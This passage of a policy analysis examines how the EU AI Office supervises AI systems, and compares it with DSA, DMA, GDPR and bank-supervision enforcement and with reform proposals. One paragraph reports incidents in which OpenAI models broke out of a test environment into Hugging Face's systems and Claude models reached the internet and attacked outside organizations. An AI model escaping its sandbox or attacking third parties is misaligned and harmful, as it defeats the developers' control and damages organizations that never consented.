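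The Office's exclusive role covers a system's provider and any business in the provider's corporate group that uses the system. An employer outside the group that buys a hiring tool remains under its national authority for its own duties, such as having a person oversee the tool. One complaint about a biased ranking of applicants could therefore lead to two cases, one against the developer in Brussels and one against the employer in its own country.

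### Three hiring tools and their supervisors

Suppose three companies each sell employers a tool that ranks job applicants. A French company trains a general-purpose model and builds the tool on it. An Italian company licenses the French model and builds a rival tool. A third group trains a model in its Irish subsidiary and builds its tool in its Portuguese subsidiary.

| Company | Who supervises the maker of the tool | What would still change the answer |
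|---|---|---|
| French company, makes model and tool | AI Office | Selling the tool business to an independent buyer |
| Italian company, licenses the model | National authorities where the tool is on sale or in use | Training its own model, being part of the French company's group, or putting the tool into a very large platform |
| Group with Irish and Portuguese subsidiaries | AI Office | Selling one of the two subsidiaries |

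The amendment was written to cover the third group. The original wording required "the same provider", so the group could have argued that its two subsidiaries were separate providers and that the Office had no authority over the tool. Now neither the split nor the countries where the subsidiaries are based make a difference.

If the French company genuinely sold its tool business and went on licensing the model to the buyer, supervision of the tool would still pass to the national authorities. Arrangements between a subsidiary and a sale are harder to classify. The amendment does not define "undertaking", which in EU competition law covers companies that act as one economic unit, usually because a parent company controls the others. A model developer that owns 40% of a hiring company and supplies its only model might or might not control it, and that would determine who supervises the hiring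 company's tool.

If LinkedIn, a very large platform, built the Italian company's tool into its site, the AI Office would supervise that version even though the company has no model of its own. National authorities would presumably still supervise the version the company sells directly to employers, so two supervisors could reach different conclusions about much the same software.

Changing a product can also change who supervises it. If the French company adapted its model to read X-rays and sold the result as a medical device, national authorities would supervise that device, and the Office would still supervise the model and the hiring tool.

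Few companies would restructure just to change supervisors. To leave the AI Office's remit, a company would have to give up part of its business, and it would then face 27 national authorities instead of the Office alone. This might suit a company that sells mainly in countries without a working authority, but such a company is unlikely to be training general-purpose models.

Ordinary takeovers are more likely to cause trouble. If the French company bought the Italian one while the Belgian authority was investigating the Italian tool, the Office would become the exclusive supervisor in the middle of the case. The new articles on the Office's role do not cover what happens to the Belgian investigation. The GDPR has the same gap. The EDPB filled it with an opinion in 2019, and the Garante lost its fine on OpenAI because of the gap.

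### Powers and fines

The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, and some additional ones, over the systems in its remit. It can order a company to open its AI system to examination, explain how the system works and keep documents. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with the help of the local police if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary.

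The Office can inspect premises only within the Union. It can search an American laboratory's office in Dublin, but not the building in California where the laboratory's researchers work. It can still demand documents and access for the systems it supervises, and keep a non-compliant system off the European market.

The maximum fine depends on the type of breach. It is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that smaller companies face the lower of the two.

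| Breach | Highest fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% |
| Breach of other duties, of an order or of a binding commitment | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breach by the provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% |

The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that defies it over an AI system. For Meta, whose revenue the Dutch authority put at about $235 million a day, the maximum would be almost $12 million a day. Norway's daily penalty on Meta in 2023 was just under €90,000.

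A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. This resembles the DPC's negotiations over AI training, except that the Office can reopen the case and fine the company if it breaks its commitments, and must publish the decision, including the company's name and the main content. The DPC disclosed neither in December 2026. However, the Office does not have to open a formal case before it talks to a company, so it could also settle matters informally, as the DPC does.

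Before it finds a company in breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. As in the original GDPR, the articles set no deadline for completing an investigation.

### A lead authority without concerned authorities

A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the Act can send the Office a reasoned request to look into it. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, stating either that it intends to act or why it will not. If the national authority disagrees with a refusal, the new articles give it no further step to take. It cannot object to a draft decision, ask a board to overrule the Office, or use an urgent procedure like the one Norway used against Meta.

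The Commission therefore resembles a GDPR lead authority with no concerned authorities. Two of the four conditions that make forum selection worthwhile no longer hold for these systems, because a company cannot choose its supervisor by choosing a country and differences between national authorities no longer matter to it. The other two hold more firmly than under the GDPR, because no other AI Act authority can open a case against the provider and no higher regulator can correct the result. The EU courts can review the Office's decisions, but getting a court to act is much harder when an enforcer has never opened a case.

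A slow or reluctant Office would therefore benefit every company it oversees. The seriousness of that risk depends on the Office's staff and on how the Commission has used similar powers elsewhere.

### Thirty-six evaluators

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office as a whole is several times larger, but many of its staff work on policy, research and innovation. The DPC had 295 employees at the end of 2025, almost half of whom handled complaints, and was still years behind with its large inquiries.

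Lawmakers knew about the problem, and the amendment requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources. Its preamble mentions the need for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the amendment gives no number and leaves the matter to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The Office can charge companies for the cost of supervising them only in cases of non-compliance, so it recovers nothing from an inquiry that clears a company. The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law on the market power of the largest platforms, is a discouraging precedent, with a staff shortfall that Zenner and Koomen put at 76%.

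Another weakness, according to an open letter to EU leaders summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), is that the strictest duties for model providers depend largely on what the companies declare about themselves, such as the computing power they used and their safety test results. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Thirty-six people can check only a few models thoroughly.

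Centralizing enforcement also means that one office sets the priorities. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CFG, mentions reports that the effective altruism movement has a strong influence in the AI Office, and concerns that the Office may put existential risk ahead of discrimination and surveillance. The reports may be exaggerated, and testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities is part of the Office's legal task. But since August the Office has also had to supervise ordinary products such as the French hiring tool. If it neglects them, no Belgian authority can act against their developers.

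### The first four months

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Refusing to supply information is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office used the new powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, received extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, the Viennese firm that represents DeepSeek in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

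Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which matter because it has few people to look for breaches itself.

The first serious test came from incidents that happened before the powers took effect or became public around that time. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked outside organizations. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's newsletter.

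Several headlines since then have announced that the EU is investigating the two companies. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings were in preparation and could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Office has not yet announced a fine or a finding of non-compliance under the AI Act.

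Four months is too short a time to call the Office slow. The DPC took almost three months to open its Instagram inquiry, and that complaint concerned terms of service that anyone could read. It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and both companies were still testing their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed the Act's reach on this ground in October.

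Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is stronger for a model already on sale, whose provider has continuing duties to assess and reduce its risks, than for a prototype that nobody outside the company can use. If the Commission loses this argument, a laboratory could keep a dangerous model out of the Act's scope by delaying its release. Central enforcement does not prevent this form of arbitrage, because the Act would not apply to the model regardless of who enforced it.

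### What the Commission did under the Digital Services Act

The Commission's supervision of the largest platforms under the DSA, which began in 2023, is the closest available test of how the AI Office will work. By the end of 2025 the Commission had opened at least a dozen formal proceedings, including against X, TikTok, Meta, AliExpress, Temu and several pornography sites. Under the GDPR, Ireland's data protection authority would have handled most of these companies' cases.

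The Commission issued the first fine on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. The case concerned X's advertising archive, its refusal to give researchers access to data, and its blue checkmarks, which users could buy but which looked like proof of identity. The table compares this case with earlier GDPR cases and with the Commission's first two DMA fines. Durations are counted from the complaint in the French case and from the opening of proceedings in the others.

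| Case | Enforcer | Start | Fine | Days | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Android, GDPR | CNIL | 25 May 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 241 | €50 million |
| Apple, DMA | Commission | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 | €500 million |
| Meta, DMA | Commission | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 | €200 million |
| X, DSA | Commission | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 718 | €120 million |
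| Instagram, GDPR | DPC | 20 August 2018 | 31 December 2022 | 1,594 | €180 million |

The Commission was more than twice as fast against X as the DPC was against Instagram, and it did not have to circulate a draft decision for objections. It took three times as long as the CNIL working alone. These comparisons slightly overstate the Commission's speed, because the X fine settled only the simpler part of the case and the Commission continued to investigate the harder allegations about illegal content and manipulation. The law also matters, because the DMA lists fairly specific duties, which left the Commission with less to prove against Apple and Meta than the DPC had to prove about Meta's contract argument.

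Binding commitments can change a platform's behavior faster than fines. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users to watch videos. TikTok withdrew the reward scheme and promised not to bring it back, and in August the Commission made that promise binding, 105 days after opening the case. The AI Office has a similar power to make commitments binding for systems in its remit.

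Zenner and Koomen argue that €120 million is too small to change the conduct of a company with X's financial backing, and they see such isolated fines as a cost of doing business. X's conduct since then fits their argument, though one company's reaction cannot prove it. On 26 January 2026, less than two months after the fine, the Commission opened another case over sexualized images that people made with Grok. According to CFG, the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and it extended an older inquiry into X's recommendation system at the same time. The Grok case was still open in spring 2026. The DPC opened a separate inquiry into the same images three weeks after the Commission did.

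The DSA could apply to Grok only because X distributed the images. CFG points out that the law would not have covered a standalone chatbot that produced the same pictures. The AI Act closed part of this gap on 2 December 2026, when its ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent took effect. Only the AI Office can enforce the ban against Grok, because xAI builds both Grok and its underlying model and because Grok is part of a very large platform.

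The Commission's two teams cannot freely combine their evidence against X. Under the amendment's preamble, evidence that one team gathers under the DSA can be used in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The DSA risk assessment is also supposed to be the starting point for examining AI inside large platforms. Zenner and Koomen add that the AI Office and the DSA and DMA teams have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes. Centralizing enforcement in the Commission has not brought the coherence that supporters expected.

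The Commission can also delay enforcement before any case opens, by not deciding which companies the rules cover. OpenAI reports that 120.4 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month, far more than the DSA's threshold. According to CFG, the Commission began considering in October 2025 whether to designate it as a very large search engine. Observers expected a decision in the first quarter of 2026, but the Commission had not made one by late spring. Without a designation, OpenAI has no duty under the DSA to assess the search function's systemic risks or submit to yearly audits. The designation makes little difference to who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, since OpenAI makes both the model and the product.

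### Tariff threats and the Digital Markets Act

The Commission negotiates trade agreements, proposes laws and depends on governments to pass them, so it is open to pressure that a data protection authority seldom faces. Zenner and Koomen cite two episodes under the DMA. In 2025 the Commission delayed its decisions on Apple and Meta after the United States threatened tariffs. In early 2026, they write, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally ordered a delay to a Google Search fine that the competition department had already prepared. More than thirty civil society organizations called this a capitulation to American pressure.

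The first episode is weaker evidence of deference to Washington than it seems. The DMA asks the Commission to try to finish such cases within twelve months, and the decisions on Apple and Meta missed that target by 29 days. The Commission fined the two companies a total of €700 million in the middle of the tariff dispute. Eight months later it fined X, while American politicians were attacking the DSA as censorship. These fines show that the Commission was not simply obeying Washington.

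The delay over Google is more serious, if the account is accurate, because the Commission's leadership caused it after the responsible officials had finished their work. By the spring of 2026 the case had lasted two years, about twice as long as the cases against Apple and Meta, and CFG cites a coalition of travel and hospitality businesses that saw no meaningful compliance. Delayed cases can still end in fines, as the Apple and Meta cases had a year earlier. But Google kept benefiting from the disputed conduct in the meantime, as Meta did during the Irish inquiry.

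Pressure can also affect enforcement without leaving a trace. Zenner and Koomen suspect that the Commission sometimes avoids opening a case to keep its options open in foreign policy, which is plausible but almost impossible to test from outside. They also report that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and that the five largest American platforms together met with the Commission more than once a day. In the advertising case, noyb had complained about ten meetings between Facebook and the DPC.

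The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so it is slightly too strong to claim that the Commission faces no independence requirement comparable to the one the GDPR imposes on national authorities. But the treaties do not protect the officials who investigate a company from the influence of the commissioners above them, who also have a trade dispute to settle. Proposals for an independent enforcement agency aim to remove that influence.

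The two companies the AI Office has questioned are American, and the Commission is also trying to bring the United States into a global agreement on AI. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed this effort after the American midterm elections in November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who announced the first information requests, also speaks for the EU in those talks. She will have to judge whether a formal case against OpenAI would strengthen her position or lose her goodwill in Washington.

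Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission also has reason to go easy on a European country's national champion when the Commission needs that country's vote on a law or the budget. Ireland has a similar incentive because its government wants to keep its technology companies, but other countries' data protection authorities can outvote the DPC in the EDPB. No similar body can overrule the Commission when it regulates a European model developer.

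The pressure and the workload would be more dangerous if the AI Act were the only law that applied to these products. The amendment leaves the GDPR intact, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act while the Irish data protection authority leads on it under the GDPR. An Italian official worried about the chatbot can ask the AI Office to act and wait up to four months for a reply, or wait for a draft decision from the Irish authority and object to it. The Italian competition authority, which obtained binding commitments from DeepSeek in 2025, can use consumer law without asking the AI Office or the Irish authority.

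## Banks and crypto firms, where central supervision has been measured

Banking offers better evidence than AI or data protection on whether central supervisors are stricter than local ones. The AI Office is too new to compare with national authorities, and data protection fines mostly reflect which companies each authority supervises. In the United States, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining the same banks. In 2014 the euro area moved its largest banks from national supervisors to the European Central Bank (ECB) and left most smaller ones under national supervision.

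### One bank, two examiners

American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing a state or national charter, or license. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A nationally chartered bank answers to a separate federal office. Because banks can choose, a simple comparison of state and federal ratings is misleading. If shaky banks prefer state charters, a state department could give worse ratings on average than a federal supervisor even if it treated every bank more leniently.

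The Riegle Act of 1994 unintentionally created a way around this problem. To spare state-chartered banks duplicate inspections, it led state and federal examiners to take turns, every 12 months at larger banks and every 18 months at smaller ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two groups of examiners from 1996 to 2010.

Suppose Ohio's banking department examines a bank in odd years and the Federal Reserve examines it in even years. Because the calendar determines who examines the bank, the Federal Reserve is no more likely to come when the bank is in trouble. Comparing each bank only with itself also removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. If ratings across thousands of such inspections are worse in federal years, the cause must be the examiners or the way banks prepare for them.

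Each inspection ends with a rating from 1 (soundest) to 5, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge. Federal examiners systematically gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners did. The gap was about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

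During turns with the stricter federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, but their lending grew as fast as before. Some started adjusting their books in the six months before a federal visit, so the measured gap probably understates the real one. The rotation covers only banks rated 1 or 2, most of them small, so the results may not apply to the largest banks.

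Agarwal and colleagues argue that the state examiners were too soft, rather than the federal examiners too strict, because the gap was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was also 40% more likely to be on the list of problem banks later. They acknowledge that these are correlations. In a 2013 draft they wrote that the inconsistency harms regulation, but in the journal version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) they wrote only that it "may".

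### Why state examiners were softer

The study tested three explanations: that state examiners protect the local economy, that they lack resources, and that the banks have captured them. It found support for the first two.

| Change of one standard deviation | Effect on the federal-state gap |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% wider |
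| Fewer examiners later hired by financial firms, a sign of weaker skills | About 25% wider |
| Less spending on training | About 10% wider |

State examiners were thus most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks are most likely to need correcting. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the banks it supervised made a measurable difference. This is relevant to arguments about the DPC, which tend to focus on headcount, although examining a small bank is a much more standard task than investigating Meta.

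Measures of corruption in a state did not predict leniency. The study also found no sign of a "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. Examiners in stricter states moved to financial firms more often. This finding does not address the objection to Niamh Sweeney's appointment at the DPC, because she moved from industry to the regulator.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that states with softer examiners attracted more banks, through new charters or relocations. The direction of cause is still uncertain, because a state eager to attract banks may also tell its examiners to be lenient. No comparable finding exists for technology companies in Ireland.

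### Europe's largest banks change supervisor

On 4 November 2014 the ECB took over direct supervision of about 130 banks, which held more than four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. Most had assets above €30 billion, though a bank could also qualify in other ways, such as by being large relative to its country's economy. Capital rules stayed the same whether the ECB or a national authority supervised the bank directly. A joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank, under a coordinator from a country other than the bank's own.

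Banks just above the €30 billion threshold should differ little from banks just below it except in their supervisor. Comparing the two groups can therefore show the effect of central supervision, but only if banks cannot choose their side of the threshold. Governments agreed on the threshold in December 2012, and the ECB applied it to banks' figures for the end of 2013, so banks had a year to adjust their size.

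*Seeking My Supervisor* (Ben-David, Cerulli and colleagues, 2018) found that some banks used that year to shrink. Banks with €30 billion to €32 billion in assets cut their balance sheets by almost 20% compared with much smaller and much larger banks. The much larger banks were also about to face the ECB's first review of their loans, so preparing for it does not explain the difference. Eight banks fell below the €30 billion threshold during 2013. Two of them had split into smaller companies, which the ECB supervised anyway, and the other six stayed with their national supervisors.

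Some of the shrinkage was real, including a drop in lending, but much of it was probably accounting. Several banks reclassified loans as bad and recognized the losses early, which reduced their assets on paper. This was an unusual form of forum selection, because the banks influenced who supervised them by changing their size rather than their location. Very few banks did this, but they accepted a visible cost to keep their old supervisor.

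The shrinking banks also make the ECB's effect seem smaller than it was, because they look like nationally supervised banks that cut back sharply. After giving less weight to banks that probably adjusted their size, Ben-David and colleagues estimated that ECB supervision reduced banks' assets by 9.2%, compared with 7.2% without the correction, and their loans by 7.5%. These estimates cover the period when banks were preparing for ECB supervision, before it had been in place for long.

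An earlier study, *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2016), compared all the banks due to come under ECB supervision with the rest, without concentrating on those near the cutoff. It found that lending by the future ECB banks grew about 5 percentage points more slowly in 2013 and 2014. These banks raised no more new equity than the rest did, but their ratio of equity to assets rose by about 0.7 points because they shrank. Even the best-capitalized of them, which had little to fear from the ECB's first review, cut their lending as much as the other future ECB banks, so they probably expected strict supervision to last.

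### Two banks lending to the same firm

German data allow a comparison that does not depend on the threshold. If a firm borrows from two banks, its chance of going bankrupt is the same for both. Large banks use their own models to estimate that chance and to set a risk weight, the share of a loan that counts when the supervisor checks whether a bank has enough capital. A €100 million loan with a 50% risk weight counts as €50 million, so a bank that must hold capital worth 10.5% of that amount needs €5.25 million. With a 57% risk weight, it needs almost €6 million. Supervisors approve the models, so a lenient supervisor can let a bank hold less capital.

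*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) follows firms that borrowed both from a larger bank that moved to ECB supervision and from a smaller bank that stayed under German supervision. Before the move, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller banks did for the same firm, even though they lost more on those loans. Afterward, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', and the gap disappeared.

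Among ECB-supervised banks of similar size, risk weights rose more where fewer members of the supervisory team came from the bank's own country. This is a strong sign of home bias, because only the make-up of the teams differed.

The German and American studies disagree about the cause, however. The German supervisors favored large banks, which is easier to explain by close relationships between supervisor and bank. If they had been protecting the local economy, one would expect them to have favored banks in trouble, but they did not. The American state examiners were also softer on larger banks, but a concern for local jobs and lending would explain that just as well.

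Haselmann and colleagues also found drawbacks to central supervision. The ECB treated banks more equally but seemed to know less about them. Among safer loans, the large banks' models became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. The large banks also cut lending to the same firm by about 10% more than the smaller banks did, and risky borrowers moved to the smaller banks. Firms that depended on the large banks sold less and employed fewer people.

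Evidence from a longer period is somewhat more favorable to the ECB. In *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026) found that euro-area banks under ECB supervision took less risk between 2010 and 2021, and that their lending grew more slowly but more steadily. Lending steadied most in countries where national supervision had been weak. Banks that stayed with national supervisors increased their lending more in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the banking system, so some of the lending that large banks gave up probably moved to them.

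### Malta's crypto licenses

Since 30 December 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has allowed a crypto exchange licensed by one national authority to serve customers throughout the EU. An exchange can therefore choose which authority decides whether it may operate.

Malta had regulated crypto firms under its own law since 2018 and issued licenses quickly. In June 2025 a senior regulatory official, quoted by Reuters and relayed by CoinGeek, questioned how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so fast. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that coordinates national markets supervisors, published a peer review of the Maltese authority on 10 July.

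According to BusinessNow.mt, the reviewers found that Malta fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on licensing. "Material issues" were still unresolved when Malta granted a license. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the reviewers could not see why Malta had not made the firm fix its main deficiencies first. A supervisor has the most leverage before it grants a license, as the DPC did over Meta before the company trained its model.

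The Maltese authority, MFSA (2025), welcomed the review as confirmation that it was largely meeting expectations, which was true of the overall result, and said this supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction for digital assets. A supervisor that judges itself partly by its country's standing in an industry has a reason to act quickly. The review also found that Malta had enough skilled staff, so more money would not have solved the problem.

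On 15 September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian markets authorities asked for ESMA to supervise the most significant crypto firms directly. According to PostTrade 360, they modeled the proposal on the ECB's supervision of banks, and ESMA would approve, monitor and sanction the firms. Agence Europe's *Crypto-assets* quotes the Italian authority's complaint of "major differences" in how national authorities supervise the market. The Austrian authority, the FMA, and its partners pointed out that national authorities only have to report to ESMA. The three authorities have an interest in the change, since firms that go to Malta for a license do not come to them.

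In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto service providers to ESMA, as part of a larger package on capital markets. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt the proposal before it can take effect. *Integrated supervision as a pillar of European capital markets* (Carmassi, Gati and colleagues, 2026), an ECB publication, makes the broader case for integrated supervision. The ECB is not neutral, because it gained its own supervisory role through the same kind of transfer.

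The Maltese case is much weaker evidence than the bank studies. The reviewers judged how Malta handled licensing and did not test whether customers of firms with Maltese licenses fared worse than others.

### What carries over to AI

Home bias is the best-supported finding, and it probably applies to AI. Ireland's economy depends far more on the companies its Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises than Ohio's does on a single small bank. The DPC has stronger legal guarantees of independence than a state banking department, which should reduce the bias but is unlikely to remove it. The bias does the most damage where one authority acts for everyone, as a GDPR lead authority does. Central supervision should reduce it, though the European Commission also faces political pressure.

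Malta's licenses are like the AI Act's certificates in that a firm can choose an approver that wants its business. The certificates are less dangerous because other countries can still ban a certified product.

Size thresholds helped the ECB concentrate on the most important banks, but any law that uses them risks the kind of avoidance seen in 2013. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, which also helps decide which systems the AI Office supervises, is hard for a growing company to stay under deliberately. A limit based on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to avoid. The ECB did not rely on size alone when two banks split themselves up, and an AI supervisor would need similar discretion. Stricter supervision of the largest companies might push riskier products toward smaller ones, as it did with German loans, though nobody has tested this for AI.

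Other features of bank supervision have no equivalent in AI oversight. Bank examiners visit on a schedule and score each bank on a common scale, while data protection authorities mostly investigate after a complaint or a scandal and give no ratings. The AI Act could eventually allow a fair comparison between national authorities, because two of them may evaluate the same hiring tool, but they would have to publish their findings in a comparable form.

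The ECB also charges the banks it supervises an annual fee, which the AI Office cannot do. Even so, the ECB underestimated the work, and four months after it started, its supervisory departments asked for 117 more permanent posts, more than three times the size of the AI Office's model-evaluation team. At several of the smaller banks whose supervision it took over, the ECB at first supplied only the team's coordinator, and the national supervisor supplied everyone else. The AI Office has far fewer experienced national staff to draw on.

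## Proposals for taking large cases out of national hands

The ECB could take over supervision of the euro area's largest banks partly because the EU treaties already let governments give it supervisory tasks. The treaties provide for no equivalent enforcer for technology companies, so reformers have either tightened the procedure that national authorities follow or looked for a lawful way to create an EU-level enforcer.

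The EU has already adopted the mildest reform, a common procedure with deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases. The legal scholars Filipe Brito Bastos and Przemysław Pałka propose moving selected GDPR cases to a central data protection authority. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, and Koomen, a technology analyst, propose creating a Digital Enforcement Agency for several digital laws.

| Question | Common procedure | Central authority for selected cases | Digital Enforcement Agency |
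|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases move? | None | GDPR cases that affect much of the Union, plus others the authority takes over | Cases against the largest platforms and AI model providers; GDPR cases only if national enforcement fails |
| Who decides? | The lead authority, or the EDPB in a dispute | The central authority | The agency's executive board |
| How fast? | Draft within 15 months, or 27 with an extension | No deadline proposed | A deadline for every stage |
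| What law must change? | None, since the regulation already exists | The GDPR | A founding act and amendments to five digital laws |
| Which known failure does it address? | The years the DPC spent on Meta before others saw a draft | Italy's loss of its case when OpenAI moved to Ireland | Delays to Commission cases under trade pressure |

### Deadlines for national authorities

The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) leaves the one-stop-shop in place and regulates the steps inside it. It will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to pass it on, and the presumed lead authority then has six weeks to confirm that the case belongs to it. After that, these limits apply:

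- The lead authority has three months to send the other authorities a summary of key issues, which sets out the main facts, the rules at stake and the planned scope of the investigation.
- The other authorities have four weeks to comment, and the lead authority has four weeks to reply. Either period can grow by two weeks.
- The lead authority has 15 months from confirming its competence to produce a draft decision. It may extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Simple cases have a 12-month limit.
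- If other authorities object to the draft, the lead authority has three months to revise it or refer the dispute to the EDPB.

The early summary is the most useful change. In Meta's advertising case, the other authorities could formally contest the DPC's narrow scope only when the draft arrived, after almost four years. Under the new procedure they would comment on the scope near the start. If they still disagreed with the lead authority about the scope of a complaint, the lead authority would have to ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. The authorities will also share an electronic case file, which the EDPB can open once a dispute reaches it. In 2022 the DPC declined to give the EDPB about twenty documents on its Instagram inquiry.

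In exchange, the other authorities lose part of their right to object later. If none of them comments on the scope, or if they all agree on it, they cannot dispute it when the draft arrives unless the lead authority has failed to investigate an agreed point or new information reveals a significant risk. This narrows the right to contest what a draft leaves out, which the General Court upheld in January 2025. Four weeks is a short time for a small authority to predict what an investigation in another country will miss.

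Complainants gain clearer rights. They can deal solely with the authority in their own country, and every complaint must end in a decision that they can challenge in court. They will see the preliminary findings, with trade secrets removed, and have three to six weeks to comment. An authority that plans to reject a complaint must first explain why and let the complainant answer. The EDPB must hear complainants only if its decision could lead to their complaint being rejected, so the Instagram complainant would still have had no hearing before the EDPB.

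### What happens when an authority is late

A step that an authority takes after its deadline is still valid. A complainant can sue an authority for failing to handle a complaint, and the court must consider whether the authority missed its deadlines. But under the GDPR, the complainant must sue in the authority's own country, so a Belgian user tired of waiting for the DPC would have to sue in Ireland.

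If the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses the new one, another authority that had warned of a need to act gains the right to impose temporary measures in its own country without proving urgency. This right applies only after an extension. If the lead authority overran its first 15 months without one, other authorities could still use the ordinary urgent procedure.

The 15 months start when the lead authority confirms its competence after receiving a complaint, but the text has no starting point for inquiries that an authority opens on its own initiative, as the DPC did with WhatsApp in 2018. The requirement to take disputes about scope to the EDPB also covers only complaints.

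According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, the idea of using the shared file as a source for objections came from Parliament. The digital rights group EDRi warns in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the resulting text may "entrench old problems and create new ones". De Gregorio and Vicinanza's *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation* (2026) weighs several routes to better enforcement and criticizes the Commission's original proposal for adding procedural complexity and giving the lead authority too prominent a role.

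Both criticisms still apply to the final text. A disputed complaint can now pass through more than a dozen separate time limits, and the same authority still runs the investigation. The DPC has the most to do under the new rules. Commissioner Dale Sunderland told IAPP that there was a "question mark" over the time limits, although he supported the regulation overall and said that its rules on hearings largely matched what the DPC already did.

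It will take years to see whether the new procedure works. A complaint filed in early April 2027 might not lead to a draft until September 2028, or September 2029 with a full extension.

### Cases of common European concern

Bastos and Pałka think the one-stop-shop suits ordinary disputes, such as one over a Hungarian pizzeria sending unwanted advertising to a former customer in Austria. They want a central authority to take over what they call cases of common European concern, in which a company's use of data threatens people's rights across the Union and national authorities cannot supervise it effectively.

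Under one proposal, four factors would identify the cases to take out of national hands: how many people and member states the case affects, how serious the threat is, how complex the legal questions are, and where the company comes from. A central authority would automatically handle cases above a threshold, such as ten million users in at least six member states. It could also take over smaller cases and hand large ones back to national authorities.

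The scheme is flexible because a rule covering every service available throughout the Union would include harmless chess websites but miss a start-up testing dangerous face recognition in three countries. But the scheme also lets the central authority decide the limits of its own powers, so a company could not be sure in advance who would supervise it, and an overworked central authority could hand back its hardest cases. The fourth factor is also questionable, because a Swedish and an American company that use data in the same way pose the same risk to users.

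De Gregorio and Vicinanza propose a more predictable test, which would reuse the existing EU categories of very large platforms under the Digital Services Act and, for generative AI, models with systemic risk. Companies would know whether the test covered them, but small dangerous companies would stay with national authorities. The test would also depend on the Commission designating platforms promptly, which it has not done with ChatGPT's search function.

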